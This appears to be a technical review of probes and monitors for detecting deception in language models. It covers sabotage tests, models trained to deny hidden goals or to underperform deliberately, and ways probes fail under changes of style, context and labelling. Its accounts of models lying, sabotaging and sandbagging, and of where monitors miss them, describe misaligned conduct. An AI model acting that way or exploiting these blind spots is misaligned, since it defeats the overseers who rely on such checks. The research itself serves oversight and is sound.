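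In the sabotage tests, an agent has an ordinary task and instructions to carry out a hidden second task. After each step, the researchers append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supply "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer and take the difference between the probe's two scores. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks. The best language-model monitors that read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976.

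By the inequality above, neither of the probes' AUROCs limits the miss rate at 1% false alarms, so the direct counts are more informative. At that false alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. This is good evidence that probes can compete with text monitors. However, the first benchmark's 700 runs cover only 14 scenarios, which are too few for a tight bound. Even if a probe had caught one randomly chosen case of sabotage in each scenario, the upper bound on its miss rate in new scenarios would be 19%. The researchers also set the threshold on the same honest steps that they used to measure false alarms.

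Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the transformer probe on lies that a reader can't identify from the transcript. They used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse on them. A denial counts as a lie if the model has the goal and as honest if it doesn't. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that had learned to assume the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. A much simpler method, which asks the model whether it had been truthful and compares the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No", did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

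One of the eight models promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to users whom the prompt marks as enterprise customers. When these users asked about the goal, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When free-tier users asked, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal. The 98% of denials that the probe didn't flag were honest if this explanation is correct, and missed lies if it isn't.

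They offer a similar explanation for the mathematics model. Its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour, which might have made the model aware of that behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but if a low probe score counts as evidence that the model held no contrary belief, researchers can reclassify any miss as a wrong label, and the probe can't fail the test. The evidence about the belief therefore has to be independent of the probe.

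### Why outside observers cannot always supply the label

Smith and colleagues, who include Chughtai from the 2025 probe paper, compare detecting strategic deception in a language model to judging whether a dog that whines to be let out is trying to fool its owner. In both cases, the behavior might instead be a trained response. We can at least guess what an animal wants, then use that and its actions to infer what it believes. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In a plain conversation, its only actions are its statements, so two contradictory statements don't show which of them it believes.

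Context can also change a model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest error in that conversation, although Gemini would normally deny being Qwen.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In a MASK scenario, Gemini played a guard who assures the President that a facility is secure. It wrote stage directions about its posture and voice, so it probably treated the exchange as fiction. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario, one of the tests of the 2025 probe. The scenario's prompt assigns the model the role of a trading bot called Alpha, so the model may be deceiving its manager or only acting out a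 character's deception.

Researchers can look for clear admissions in the model's written reasoning, but they will then label any deception it doesn't write down as "honest". Cooney and colleagues point out that this difficulty is partly circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires some method of detecting the lie. A verified test set can therefore contain only lies that some method exposes. For their hidden-goal test, for example, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's reasoning, so the test excluded deception that left no trace there. They then removed the reasoning before the probe read the transcript.

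### How wrong labels change the bound

The bound depends only on the test cases, so wrong training labels may produce a worse probe but don't invalidate the bound. Wrong test labels do affect it, and labeling a deceptive case honest has very different consequences from labeling an honest case deceptive.

Suppose a share u of the cases labelled deceptive are really honest, and a test shows that the detector passes at most a share M of all the cases with that label. In the worst case, every case it passed was truly deceptive, so its miss rate on the correctly labelled cases is at most M/(1 − u). If M is 1% and a fifth of the deceptive labels are wrong, the limit rises only to 1.25%.

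Deceptive cases with the label "honest" are more damaging, because they never count as misses. If they make up a share r of all deceptive cases, the detector may pass every one of them, so

miss rate ≤ r + (1 − r) × M/(1 − u).

With r = 10%, the limit in the example rises from 1.25% to 11.1%. When the detector correctly flags one of these cases, the flag counts as a false alarm in the test. Researchers may then raise the threshold, which leads to more misses.

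Label errors also limit how low the bound can go. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate, by comparison with another language model's classifications, that 0.74% of the labels in their training collection are wrong, which is a low rate for such difficult labels. But if 0.74% of the deceptive cases in a test set were labeled "honest", no number of test cases could bring the bound below 0.74%, so collecting 30,000 deceptive cases to prove a bound of 0.01% would be pointless.

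When deception is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can cause honest outputs mislabelled as deceptive to outnumber the deceptive ones. Suppose one output in a thousand is deceptive and the labelling process mislabels 0.74% of honest outputs and 0.74% of deceptive ones. About 88% of the outputs labelled deceptive are then honest, so a perfect detector would appear to miss about 88% of deception.

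### What has to be true inside the model

Even with perfect labels, test results would certify a detector only on the tested population. Smith and colleagues argue that we can expect a detector to work beyond its training examples only if some consistent internal mechanism operates whenever the model deceives. In the easiest case, the model has a deception feature that is always active when it deceives, as either a cause or a by-product of the deception.

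They contrast this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves to open a line for another. The program may find each of these moves by searching through possible continuations, without any internal feature for "discovered attack". An observer can recognise the pattern in its games, but a probe may find nothing common to the program's internal states when it plays these moves. A model's deception could be similar, with each instance coming from a separate calculation about what to say. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work exactly like the chess program, but they expect simpler, reflex-like forms of deception to have separate mechanisms by default. In that case, a probe that catches every example of one form might catch none of another.

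## Changes of style, kind of deception and conversation

A deceptive output in use may differ from the test cases in its wording, the way it deceives, or the conversation that came before it. Experiments on each change have found readouts that are almost perfect on their own test data but perform at or below chance on other data.

### The same lies in a different style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, changed only the style of the answers. Four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open language models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. Kumar trained a linear probe on each model's last-token activations to distinguish the honest answers from the false ones. Kumar then added a style, such as pirate, poetic or sarcastic, to both instructions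 and tested the same probes on 200 honest and 200 false answers in each of eight styles.

| Model | AUROC on plain answers | Average over eight styles | Worst style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.499 (pirate) |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.542 (robotic) |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.566 (sarcastic) |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.429 (robotic) |

Kumar's explanation is that the false answers in the training data differed from the honest ones in tone as well as content, and that a style instruction overrides the difference in tone. Larger models follow such instructions more closely, so their probes lose more. The smallest model doesn't fit this explanation well, because it followed the style instructions poorly, yet its probe lost more than the 4B model's.

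More varied training data largely fixed the probes. Kumar retrained the 4B and 27B probes on plain answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. Average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for 4B and 0.983 for 27B. Kumar concludes that the collapse came from narrow training data, not from a limit in what the activations contain.

But the added styles explain only part of the improvement. The 27B probe read layer 27 in the first test and layer 34 in the second. A probe trained only on plain answers scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles at layer 34, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Adding styles to the training data raised the layer-34 score by only 0.062. The 4B probe trained on plain answers also scored higher in the second test, at 0.916 compared with 0.778, and the change of layer that Kumar describes for the 27B model doesn't explain that increase.

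The scores on plain answers did not indicate a problem at layer 27. Past the first 30% of the layers, every layer of every model had an AUROC above 0.996 on those answers. Someone who picks a layer by its score on ordinary test data is therefore choosing almost at random among layers whose readouts may react very differently to a change of style.

Even the repaired probes miss some lies. On sarcastic answers, the retrained 27B probe had an AUROC of 0.932. The inequality used for the knowledge direction implies that this probe misses at least 5.9% of sarcastic lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The AUROC alone doesn't rule out that it misses all of them at that rate.

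### One direction or several

Kumar also argues that deception does not lie along a single direction. The evidence comes from probes limited to the first few principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A probe using only the first component had an AUROC between 0.609 and 0.804, depending on the model. With the first five components the range was 0.908 to 0.990, and with ten the AUROC was at least 0.977 for every model.

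These results don't contradict the version of the linear hypothesis that a detector needs. A probe on five components computes a weighted sum of them, which is also a weighted sum of the original activation entries. It therefore still uses a single direction, as does the full probe that scored at least 0.998. The experiment shows that the direction separating honest from false answers isn't the one along which activations vary most. There was little reason to expect otherwise, since topic and length may cause more variation than honesty does.

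Kumar also tested whether a subspace, a small set of directions, contains most of the change from honest to deceptive activations. Kumar subtracted each honest activation from its deceptive counterpart and computed the principal components of the differences, then reversed the signs of randomly chosen differences 1,000 times. No model had a component that varied more than in 95% of the reversed sets.

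This test could hardly have found a significant subspace. Principal components depend on the products of a vector's entries, and flipping the sign of the whole vector leaves every product unchanged. The usual method subtracts the average difference first. Flipping signs then does have an effect, but only because the subtraction removes the shared shift from honest to deceptive in the real data and leaves it in the flipped data. A linear readout would use that shared shift. In the eight comparisons that Kumar reports in detail, the first component had 0.80 to 1.00 times the variance it needed to count as significant, as one would expect if the test is biased against finding anything. The lack of a significant subspace is therefore weak evidence that deception has no compact linear form.

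### Probes for particular kinds of deception

Changing the kind of deception did more lasting damage. Kumar trained separate probes on false answers to factual questions, on role-play in which a character has to deceive, and on answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. For the 27B model, the AUROCs were:

| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
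|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 means that the probe ranks the honest case above the deceptive one in 85% of pairs. Reversing the sign of its score would give 0.85, so the probe's direction carries information about the new kind of deception. But a detector with fixed weights would usually score the honest case as more deceptive. Some of the contrast may come from how Kumar built the three datasets, since a probe can score 1.00 on its own dataset by picking up any consistent difference between the honest and deceptive texts.

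Natarajan and colleagues asked whether it helps to design a probe for one kind of deception. They used Gemma 2 9B and the training method of the 2025 probe. They took 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including evasion, bluffing and white lies, and wrote a pair of instructions for each, one to use that kind of deception and one to do the opposite. They tested the probes on ten datasets.

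| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| General probe with the original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic, because it takes the best of 16 probes on each dataset after seeing all their scores. To check how much of the gain was luck, the researchers split each dataset in half. The probe that did best on one half also did best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also generated artificial examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but it ranked among the top three for only 8. Specialised probes seem to help, though the names of the kinds are an imperfect guide to which probe will work.

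The largest gain was on lies told under pressure about facts the model knows, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers an awkward question about the 737 MAX. The general probe flags the answer, but a probe for outright lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may react when a model says something its role gives it reason not to say.

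Probes trained separately on each of the ten datasets reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on new examples from nine of them, so almost every dataset has a good linear readout of its own. These results don't rule out a single readout that works for all ten, because the general probe was trained on instructions and plain facts, not on any of the ten datasets.

One could also run all 16 specialised probes and flag an output if any of them does. This detector misses a lie only if every probe misses it, so its miss rate on each kind of lie is at most that of the best probe for that kind. But its false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the individual rates, or 16% if each probe's rate is 1%. Guaranteeing a total of at most 1% would require lowering each probe's rate to about 0.06%, which would make each probe miss more lies.

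Changing the topic is a much milder test than changing the kind of deception. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject, such as history, and tested it on two others. All six combinations of training and test subject gave an AUROC of 1.000. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template.

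### Conversations that reverse a readout

Earlier conversation can change what a readout means even when the question and answer stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a linear readout of factual truth in Gemma 3 27B. They supplied "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer to each question and trained a logistic regression on the activation at that word to predict whether the answer was factually right. To track the readout over a conversation, they subtracted the false answer's score from the factual answer's score and summed the differences over all questions. A negative margin means the false answers score higher overall.

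In a first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for reversed answers. After two example questions, the margin was negative, possibly because the readout had learned only which answer was expected of the model. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, to find a readout that kept its meaning under that instruction.

They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. By the end of each, the new readout had reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. Its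 accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

Neither script came from Gemma, but the readout changed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so the reversal can happen whether or not the model produces the words. The model's role in the text seems to matter more. Science-fiction stories, presented as written by the model on request, moved the readout much less. In a script where two models argue for and against their own consciousness, the readout switched back and forth with the speaker. The 12B model showed similar reversals, and the 4B model showed little change.

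The study covers only a few conversations, several of them extreme, so it shows that reversals occur but not how common they are. It also leaves open whether the affected answers are lies. Lampinen and colleagues think the activations follow the role the model is playing, and a model playing a believer in chakras may not be trying to deceive anyone. But after the chakra conversation, a false claim about chakras would score as true and pass the two-step detector described earlier, even if the model made the claim to mislead.

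### One readout for every context

The reversal separates two statements that are easy to confuse. Let a context be a kind of conversation, and let f be the feature to recover. The first statement is:

There are weights w and a constant b such that, for every context and every input x in it, |w·a(x) + b − f(x)| ≤ e.

The second only reverses the order:

For every context, there are weights w and a constant b such that, for every input x in it, |w·a(x) + b − f(x)| ≤ e.

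The first implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first. For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first entry indicates truth at the start of a conversation and falsehood at the end. The second entry is 1 at the start and −1 at the end.

| Point in the conversation | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| End | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

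Truth can be read perfectly from the first entry at the start of the conversation and from its negative at the end, so the second statement holds with no error. But over the whole conversation, a statement is false exactly when the two entries differ. This is an exclusive-or, so, as with lying, no linear readout of the two entries can separate true statements from false ones, and the first statement fails for every e below 1/2.

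Real activations have thousands of entries, and one of the others may store truth in a form that the conversation doesn't change. So the reversal of one fitted readout doesn't prove that every readout reverses. But it does show that a good score in short conversations is not evidence for the first statement, even with opposite day added to the training data.

A fixed detector needs the first statement to hold because it uses the same weights for every output. If only the second holds, the detector also needs a rule that identifies the context and selects the matching readout. If this rule selects the wrong readout for a share r of deceptive outputs, and the matching readouts miss a share m of deceptive outputs, the detector misses at most r + m of them. With r = 5% and m = 1%, the limit is 6%, most of it from selecting the wrong readout. The rule also has to distinguish between topics, because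 after the chakra conversation the old readout still worked for general facts and failed only for questions about chakras.

### When the mix of deceptive cases changes

Even a readout with constant weights and a stable meaning can have a higher miss rate in use than in testing, simply because the cases it misses become more common. Suppose that no deceptive case is more than L times as frequent among deceptive cases in use as among those in testing. Then

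miss rate in use ≤ L × miss rate in testing.

The proof is that each case the detector misses is at most L times as frequent in use as in testing, so the total frequency of missed cases is too. This applies to the true miss rate in testing, so an observed rate of 1% first needs the allowance for sampling error described earlier. If the true rate is 1% and L is 5, the detector misses at most 5% of deception in use. If L is 200, the limit is 200%, which guarantees nothing because a miss rate can't exceed 100%.

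The second case is easy to produce. Suppose 99.5% of the lies in a test are plain and 0.5% are sarcastic, and the detector misses 0.5% of the plain lies and all of the sarcastic ones. Its miss rate in the test is about 1%. If every lie in use is sarcastic, sarcastic lies are 200 times as frequent as in the test, and the detector misses all of them. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% in use with L = 200, researchers would need to show a miss rate of at most 0.005% in testing, which takes about 60,000 deceptive test cases without a miss.

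Measuring the miss rate separately for each kind gives a better limit, because one can then weight each rate by how common that kind is in use. If 5% of lies in use are sarcastic, the same detector misses 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 5.5%. This assumes that cases within each kind are distributed as they were in the test. It also requires knowing how common each kind is in use, which is hard for undetected deception. If a kind occurs in use but never in the test, no finite L exists, and its whole share counts as missed.

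### A bound for new inputs

Learning theorists have a bound that doesn't require every new case to appear in the old data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier trained on one population and applied to another. For linear readouts with a threshold, their result is

new error ≤ old error + D + λ.

The joint error λ belongs to the best single readout for both populations. One adds its error on the old population to its error on the new one and takes the smallest total that any readout achieves. The distance D compares pairs of readouts. Any two readouts disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones, and D is the largest gap between these shares for any pair. (The paper defines its distance as twice this number and halves it in the bound.)

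The proof compares the trained readout h with the best joint readout h*. Whenever h is wrong on a new input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on new inputs. That rate is at most D higher than on old inputs. Whenever they disagree on an old input, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their old errors. The new error of h is therefore at most its old error plus D plus the joint error, which is the sum of the old and new errors of h*. For example, if h has an old error of 1%, D is 3% and the joint error is 2%, the new error of h is at most 6%.

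A representation hypothesis with a single readout is a claim that λ is small. If one readout has an error of at most e on each population, λ is at most 2e. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if one of the allowed classifiers labels both populations correctly. Here, that means a single linear readout makes no mistakes on either. The weaker claim, that each context has its own readout, does not limit λ in this way. In the two-entry example, each population has a perfect readout, but any single readout gets at least one of the four cases wrong. If true and false statements are equally common, λ is 1/2.

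The hypothesis does not constrain D, and a readout trained on one population can fail on another even when λ is small. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found such a case in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on five kinds of true and false statement, such as definitions, facts and events in fiction, transferred well between those kinds, but their AUROC fell to about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the user has asked for false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie because it violates the user's expectation. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each as a probe trained on that kind alone.

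So a good joint readout existed, but training on the five kinds of statement didn't find it. At an AUROC of 0.55, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate is at least 22.5% at any threshold. If the old error were 2% and the joint error 5%, D would have to be at least 15.5%.

D is hard to control because it tends to grow as a model represents more features linearly. Suppose a linear readout flags every pirate answer and no plain ones. A readout with all its weights set to zero is also linear, and it never flags anything. The two agree on all plain answers and disagree on all pirate answers, so D is 1 and the bound is useless. A deception probe might still work perfectly on pirate answers, as Kumar's retrained probes nearly did, but this theorem can't guarantee it.

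Allowing fewer readouts makes D smaller and easier to estimate. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate D from unlabelled samples by adding a term for sampling error. For readouts of 8,192 activation entries, a million samples from each population and 95% confidence, their formula gives an extra term of 1.95, which is larger than any possible error rate. If the readouts may use only five directions, fixed in advance, the extra term is about 0.05. However, λ may increase, because the best joint readout must now use the same five directions.

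Changing the network instead of the readouts involves a similar trade-off. Some methods train a network to give old and new inputs similar activations, which reduces D. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case where this raised the joint error well above the original network's. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), later bounds use other distances and losses but still combine the old error with a distance between the populations. A better theorem is therefore unlikely to remove the need to control both.

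The bound also limits only average error, so it must be divided by the base rate of deception to limit the miss rate. If deceptive and honest outputs have equal weight, the miss rate is at most twice the error, or 12% in the example above. But drawing a balanced sample from outputs in use requires knowing which ones are deceptive.

### What broader training data can repair

The evidence partly supports the explanation that all these probes failed because their training data had too little variety. Kumar's added styles helped with styles the probe had never seen, and the joint probe of Ying and colleagues worked on lies that narrower probes had missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 28 families of falsehood, and these probes transferred to sabotage and to most of the hidden goals tested, though neither resembles most of the training data.

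However, testing a probe on an unseen style does not test it on an unseen kind of deception. In Kumar's experiment, every false answer in both training and testing followed an instruction to answer a factual question falsely. Ying and colleagues' joint probe succeeded on new examples, but its training data included every kind of deception it was tested on. This establishes that a common readout exists for those kinds, but not that the same readout works for a new kind. Lampinen and colleagues did test a new situation after broadening the training data, and the readout still reversed, though they had added only one context, opposite day.

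The transfer results of Hollinsworth and colleagues are better evidence, because the test settings were new. They also found that performance on sabotage improved as the training set grew. But each smaller training set drew equally on all 28 families, so this comparison measures the benefit of adding examples, not of adding families. About three-quarters of the collection consists of existing datasets with added follow-up questions, such as whether the assistant had answered accurately, so the families vary less in format than their number suggests. The collection also covers only knowing falsehoods, so it gives no reason to expect the probes to catch a model that misleads with true statements.

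Success on a few unseen kinds of deception is also weak evidence of success on the rest. Suppose each kind counts as a single test case, as with the 64 lying prompts earlier, and a fixed probe succeeds on every kind absent from its training. With four such kinds, the 95% upper limit on the share of kinds it fails on is 53%. With 28, it is still 10%. Even these limits assume that the researchers drew the kinds at random from all the ways a model might deceive, and nobody has a list of those.

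## Training labels that fit two different readings

More varied training data helps only if it includes cases in which the intended feature differs from the other features that training could find instead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists a standing difficulty of probing, which is that a probe picks up whatever correlates with its labels. A truth readout trained on honest answers has this problem, because in those answers what the model says always matches what it holds true. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game to measure what happens to a probe trained on such answers.

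### The secret-bit game

The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks the language model for the bit. The model's task is to give an ally the correct value and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also contains a new letter code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with one letter.

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
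|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one researcher trains a probe for the true bit on ally trials, and another trains a probe for the prescribed answer on the same trials. Their labels are identical, so they get the same weights. Testing on more ally trials can't show which feature the probe reads, because the labels are identical there too. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The random code rules out a third possible reading, the answer letter, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two.

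On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. Switching from the true bit to the prescribed answer therefore swaps the labels in every pair of cases that the AUROC compares, but leaves the scores alone. Every pair that was in the right order is now in the wrong order, and vice versa, while ties still count half. Therefore

AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

For any model and any layer, a probe that scores 0.1 as a truth probe on rival trials scores 0.9 as a probe for the prescribed answer.

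### Probes that rank the truth backwards

Jayabahu trained several models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward, and instructed other models to deceive rivals. For each model, two probes were trained to predict the true bit, one on ally trials alone and the other on both ally and rival trials. Both probes read the last layer just before the answer. The table gives each probe's AUROC for the true bit on new rival trials.

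| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

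The mixed-fitted probe recovers the bit from the same activations that gave an AUROC of 0.006, so training had not made the truth unreadable in Gemma. The mixed-fitted probe also isn't just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. In the last layer of four reward-trained models, the two probes' directions were 54° to 58° apart, whereas a reversed probe would be 180° apart from the original.

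A two-step detector, which compares the truth reading with the model's answer, would fail if it used the ally-fitted probe. The inequality used earlier for AUROCs implies that no threshold lets this probe read both values of the bit well. With an AUROC of 0.006 and equally common bits, the probe misreads the bit on at least 49.7% of rival trials. Each wrong reading matches the model's false answer, so the detector would miss at least about half of Gemma's lies.

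Aliasing doesn't always lead to the wrong reading. The last two models in the table had learned to give every rival the same bit, which was false about half the time by chance. The labels on their ally trials were just as ambiguous, but their ally-fitted probes mostly followed the truth. An ally-fitted probe can also score high when the model lies to every rival. Mistral-7B did so under instruction in a version without the letter code, and its probe scored 0.970, though the model told allies the truth only 53% of the time. In the recorded cases where at least 98% of answers to allies were true and at least 99% of answers to rivals were false, no ally-fitted probe scored above 0.056 at the last layer. Jayabahu treats this as an observed association, not a rule.

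The mixed-fitted probes had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted ones about 350. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers of examples, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Each run also had only about 150 rival test trials. Even if a threshold fixed in advance had made no errors on 150 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate would be 2%.

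A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. To test this, Jayabahu made the bit depend on a comparison, such as whether queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. On Gemma, a mixed-fitted probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. On the inferred bit, it stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which makes simple copying unlikely there. However, Gemma answered allies correctly only 73.3% of the time in this version, and three attempts to train a model to deceive reliably about an inferred bit failed. The most striking result, near-total inversion in a model that always deceives rivals, has therefore been shown only for stated bits.

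### Two probes that pass the same check

The choice of a probe's training data can matter even when the model's weights don't change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and fitted a probe to the ally trials under one instruction. Jayabahu then applied that probe, without refitting it, to the rival trials under the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu refitted a probe to the ally trials under each instruction.

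The frozen probe's AUROCs were between 0.875 and 1.000, which suggests that no instruction reversed the model's representation of the truth. The refitted probes' AUROCs were between 0.080 and 1.000, and the low scores could be mistaken for such a reversal. Under one instruction, both probes were perfectly accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Fitting to ally trials therefore produced a bad readout even though at least one good one existed. A researcher without labelled rival trials would have had no reason to prefer either probe.

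Differences in behaviour don't explain the spread in the probes' scores. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Freezing a probe doesn't always solve this problem. When Jayabahu applied a mixed-fitted probe from the stated-bit task, unchanged, to the inferred-bit task on Gemma, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. A probe refitted to the inferred-bit task reached 1.000. Freezing keeps the readout constant, so a change in scores must come from the activations, but it doesn't ensure that the readout had the intended meaning.

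The 2025 deception probe has a related ambiguity, because its training labels mark dishonest instructions, not lies. If a model writes its own answers under equal numbers of honest and dishonest instructions, the labels "dishonest instruction" and "lie" agree on a share

½[(1 − h) + l]

of the trials that call for deception, where h is its rate of lying under the honest instruction and l its rate under the dishonest one. A perfectly obedient model has h = 0 and l = 1, so the labels always agree. Llama lied in 11.8% and 68.8% of these cases respectively, which gives agreement of 78.5% and leaves some cases that could separate the labels. The 2025 probe had no such cases, because its researchers inserted true facts as the replies under both instructions.

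Jayabahu fitted probes to the instruction label in the game and checked whether they distinguished obedient lies from disobedient truthful answers. At the last layer, the AUROC was 0.607 with one wording left out of training and 0.080 with another. The two results come from different probes and different test wordings, but neither result is a reason to trust that an instruction probe tracks lying.

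### The missing condition

The representation hypothesis says that a good readout exists. A guarantee also needs a reason to think that training will find that readout or one that agrees with it. Let f be the feature, s* the intended readout, and H the set of readouts that training is allowed to choose. The identification condition, with tolerances e and d, is:

For every s in H, if |s(x) − f(x)| ≤ e for every training input x, then |s(x) − s*(x)| ≤ d for every covered input x.

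If s* has an error of at most e* on the covered inputs, any readout that fits the training data has an error of at most e* + d on them. If e* + d is below 1/2, thresholding the readout at 1/2 classifies every covered input correctly. Readouts can use different directions without violating the condition, as long as their scores agree on the covered inputs. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) observes that definitions of identifiability generally need stronger assumptions when they allow fewer alternative solutions. Similarly, a smaller d generally needs stronger assumptions here.

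A matching condition for average error requires every readout with a training error of at most e to fall on the same side of the threshold as s* for all but a share d of the covered deceptive outputs. Such a readout's miss rate is then at most d higher than that of s*.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, studied a closely related condition. For each classifier, take the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest error any allowed classifier achieves. Call this excess E on the training population and E′ on the new one. Their condition requires constants C and ρ such that, for every allowed classifier,

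(E′)^ρ ≤ C × E.

With C = 1 and ρ = 1, an excess of 1% in training means an excess of at most 1% on the new population. With ρ = 2 instead, the limit is 10%. The two populations don't need to share any inputs. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs lie on two spheres of different sizes centred on the origin, and every classifier is a flat boundary through the origin. Scaling a point up or down never moves it across such a boundary, so every classifier has the same error on both spheres.

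The condition can also hold for transfer in one direction and fail in the other. In the secret-bit game, a readout that does well on both ally and rival trials must do well on ally trials. But a readout of the prescribed answer is right on every ally trial and wrong on every rival trial, so if that readout is allowed, no constants C and ρ work for transfer from allies to rivals.

### A two-dimensional example

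Suppose an activation has just two entries, the true bit t and the prescribed answer p. Ally trials have the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), while rival trials have (0, 1) and (1, 0). For any number α, the readout

s = αt + (1 − α)p

gives exactly 0 and 1 on the two ally activations. On the rival activation (1, 0), where the true bit is 1, it gives α, and on (0, 1) it gives 1 − α. With α = 1 it reads the truth, with α = 0 it reads the prescribed answer, and with α = 1/2 it scores both rival activations the same. Since α can be any number, these readouts can disagree with the truth by any amount on rival trials, and the identification condition fails for every d.

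*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) avoids such cases by assuming that only the zero probe gives 0 on every input under study. This ensures that different probes measure different concepts. The assumption fails on ally trials, because t − p is a non-zero probe that gives 0 on all of them.

A penalty on large weights does single out one readout, but not necessarily the right one. In this example, the smallest weights that fit the ally trials exactly are 0.5 and 0.5. If the layer stores the prescribed answer three times as strongly, the activation is (t, 3p) and the smallest weights are 0.1 and 0.3, so the score is

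s = 0.1t + 0.9p.

Rival trials with a true bit of 1 now score 0.1, and those with a true bit of 0 score 0.9, so the AUROC for the truth is 0, although weights of 1 and 0 would separate the two groups perfectly. If real networks store the upcoming answer more strongly in later layers, the same effect could explain why ally-fitted probes tend to invert there, but that is a guess.

When activations have the form (t, p), adding the rival trials with a true bit of 1 to the training data forces α to be 1, because those trials have activation (1, 0) and label 1. The only remaining exact fit reads the truth, and it also gives the right score on (0, 1), the group still missing from training.

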